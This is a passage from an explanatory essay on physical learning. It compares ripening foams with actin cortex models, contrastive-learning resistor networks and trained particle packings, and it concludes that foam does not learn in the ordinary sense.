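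The case for the actin cortex is clearer, because a cell needs it to stay rigid. *Building rigid networks with prestress and selective pruning* (2023) notes that the cortex replaces its actin filaments about every 30 seconds, which takes a lot of energy. A local rule that protects filaments under tension from removal could keep the mesh rigid as the stresses on it change. *Mechanosensitive Remodeling Sustains Rigidity Homeostasis in Actin Cortex Models* describes two related models in which the parts of the mesh keep diffusing while its stiffness stays steady, and the mesh can recover from drastic damage.

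Liu's approach can also lead to predictions that experiments can check. Liu, Sadjad Arzash and Lisa Manning modelled a tissue in the fruit-fly embryo that doubles in length in two hours without changing its area. They compared several ways of adjusting the tension along the edges between cells, including gradient descent calculated for the whole tissue and a local rule in which each edge changed its tension according only to its own tension, length and direction. Both can stretch the tissue, but they produce different cell shapes and edge directions. The local rule agreed better with the experimental data. A comparable test for foam would need a proposed cost function other than energy, and evidence that the bubbles lower it.

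### Physical systems that learn a task

*Learning Without Neurons in Physical Systems* (Stern and Murugan, 2023) reviews the growing field of physical learning, in which systems learn without neurons. Some of the best-developed examples are electrical networks built at Penn by Liu, Sam Dillavou, Menachem Stern and Douglas Durian. The resistors in these networks adjust themselves, so the networks learn to fit data and classify inputs without a processor calculating the changes. Durian also introduced the bubble model in the 1990s.

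The networks use contrastive learning, which compares two states. In the free state, the trainer applies the inputs and current flows until the voltages settle. In the clamped state, the trainer also moves the output towards the desired value. Each resistor then changes according to the difference between its own voltages in the two states.

Take two resistors in series between 1 volt and 0 volts, each with a conductance of 1. The point between them is at 0.5 volts, and the task is to bring it to 0.6. In the free state, each resistor has 0.5 volts across it. When the trainer holds the output at 0.6, the first has 0.4 volts and the second 0.6. In a simple version of the rule, the change in conductance is the square of the free voltage minus the square of the clamped voltage:

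first resistor: 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09

second resistor: 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11

The new conductances are 1.09 and 0.89, which bring the free output to 0.55 volts. Each repetition of the procedure brings the output closer to 0.6 volts, where the two states become identical and the changes stop. Each resistor can adjust without information about the other because the current carries the effect of the error through the network.

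A packing of soft particles can also acquire a chosen property, although here a computer makes the adjustments. Zu and Goodrich (2026), in *Learning by training*, simulated 128 particles in two dimensions and trained the packing's Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. Gradient descent changed the particles' diameters to reduce the squared difference between the actual ratio and the target. After each change, the packing relaxed to a nearby energy minimum.

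The first run, from a ratio of 0.587 to 0.5, took about 4,500 steps, and at one point about 20 contacts changed at once. Zu and Goodrich then moved the target back and forth between 0.5 and 0. After 23 cycles, the packing reached targets within this range in fewer than 1,000 steps, without making or breaking any contacts. Targets just outside it took more than ten times as many steps. An experimenter could therefore find both ends of the training range by trying different targets, so the packing had in effect stored them. Zu and Goodrich attribute this memory to abrupt changes in the gradient when particles gain or lose contact.

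### Does foam learn?

Zu and Goodrich's simulation changes the size of each particle, as ripening does, and then lets the packing relax. The simulation adjusts the diameters to bring the material closer to a target, whereas in the foam, large bubbles tend to grow and small ones to shrink regardless of how this affects the foam's properties.

The foam therefore has no task, unless reaching low energy counts as one, in which case the marble in honey has one too. The foam also has no error signal, because the forces on a bubble depend on its present overlaps and carry no information about a desired response. The resistors get this information from the difference between the free and clamped states.

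Learning should also leave a lasting change that improves performance. A sheared foam stays softer for a while, but ripening gradually erases this effect, and nothing suggests that the softening makes the foam better at anything. A scrambled foam recovers its usual averages by itself, whereas a trained network given random parameters would lose what it had learned and need its training data to recover. Scrambling does not change the bubble sizes, so they could in principle hold a record of the foam's past, but ripening gradually erases that too.

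A ripening foam doesn't learn in the ordinary sense of the word. Penn Engineering's suggestion about learning in a broader, mathematical sense is more modest and has some merit. Foams, tissues and networks all have many parts whose adjustments can lower a global quantity, and methods for studying one may be useful for another. The fruit-fly model shows that sharing methods in this way can be productive. But if every descent in many dimensions counts as learning, the word means little more than "relaxation". The suggestion is more informative for living cells, where researchers can identify a function and test whether local rules improve it.

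Foam also lacks a feature that Liu considers common to tunable systems, namely more adjustable variables than constraints. The extra variables give a system many good solutions and make it robust to damage. A jammed foam can't satisfy all its constraints at once.

### What an adaptive foam would need

Penn Engineering also suggests that the finding could help engineers design adaptive materials. To learn, a material would need a way to compare its present response with the desired one, and parts that could change in response to the difference. Amsterdam Science Park (2026) describes an example by Corentin Coulais and colleagues, who built contrastive learning into the elastic skeleton of a metamaterial, a material whose properties come mainly from its structure. People can teach the metamaterial a change of shape, and it retains what it has learned.

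Bubble sizes would be natural variables to adjust in a foam, since Zu and Goodrich showed that particle sizes can control a packing's elasticity. Engineers would have to replace Zu and Goodrich's computer with a local rule, such as making the gas exchange between two bubbles depend on the difference between a free and a clamped state. No such foam seems to exist yet.

Ordinary ripening would then be a problem because it would keep changing the bubble sizes after training. Engineers could stop it by choosing a gas that hardly passes between bubbles, as Schott and colleagues did in their non-ageing foams, but this would also remove the mechanism for adjusting the sizes. An alternative is to follow the cortex models, in which the parts keep moving and a local rule continually restores the function. The foam could likewise keep rearranging if gas exchange pushed its properties back towards the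 target faster than ripening moved them away from it.
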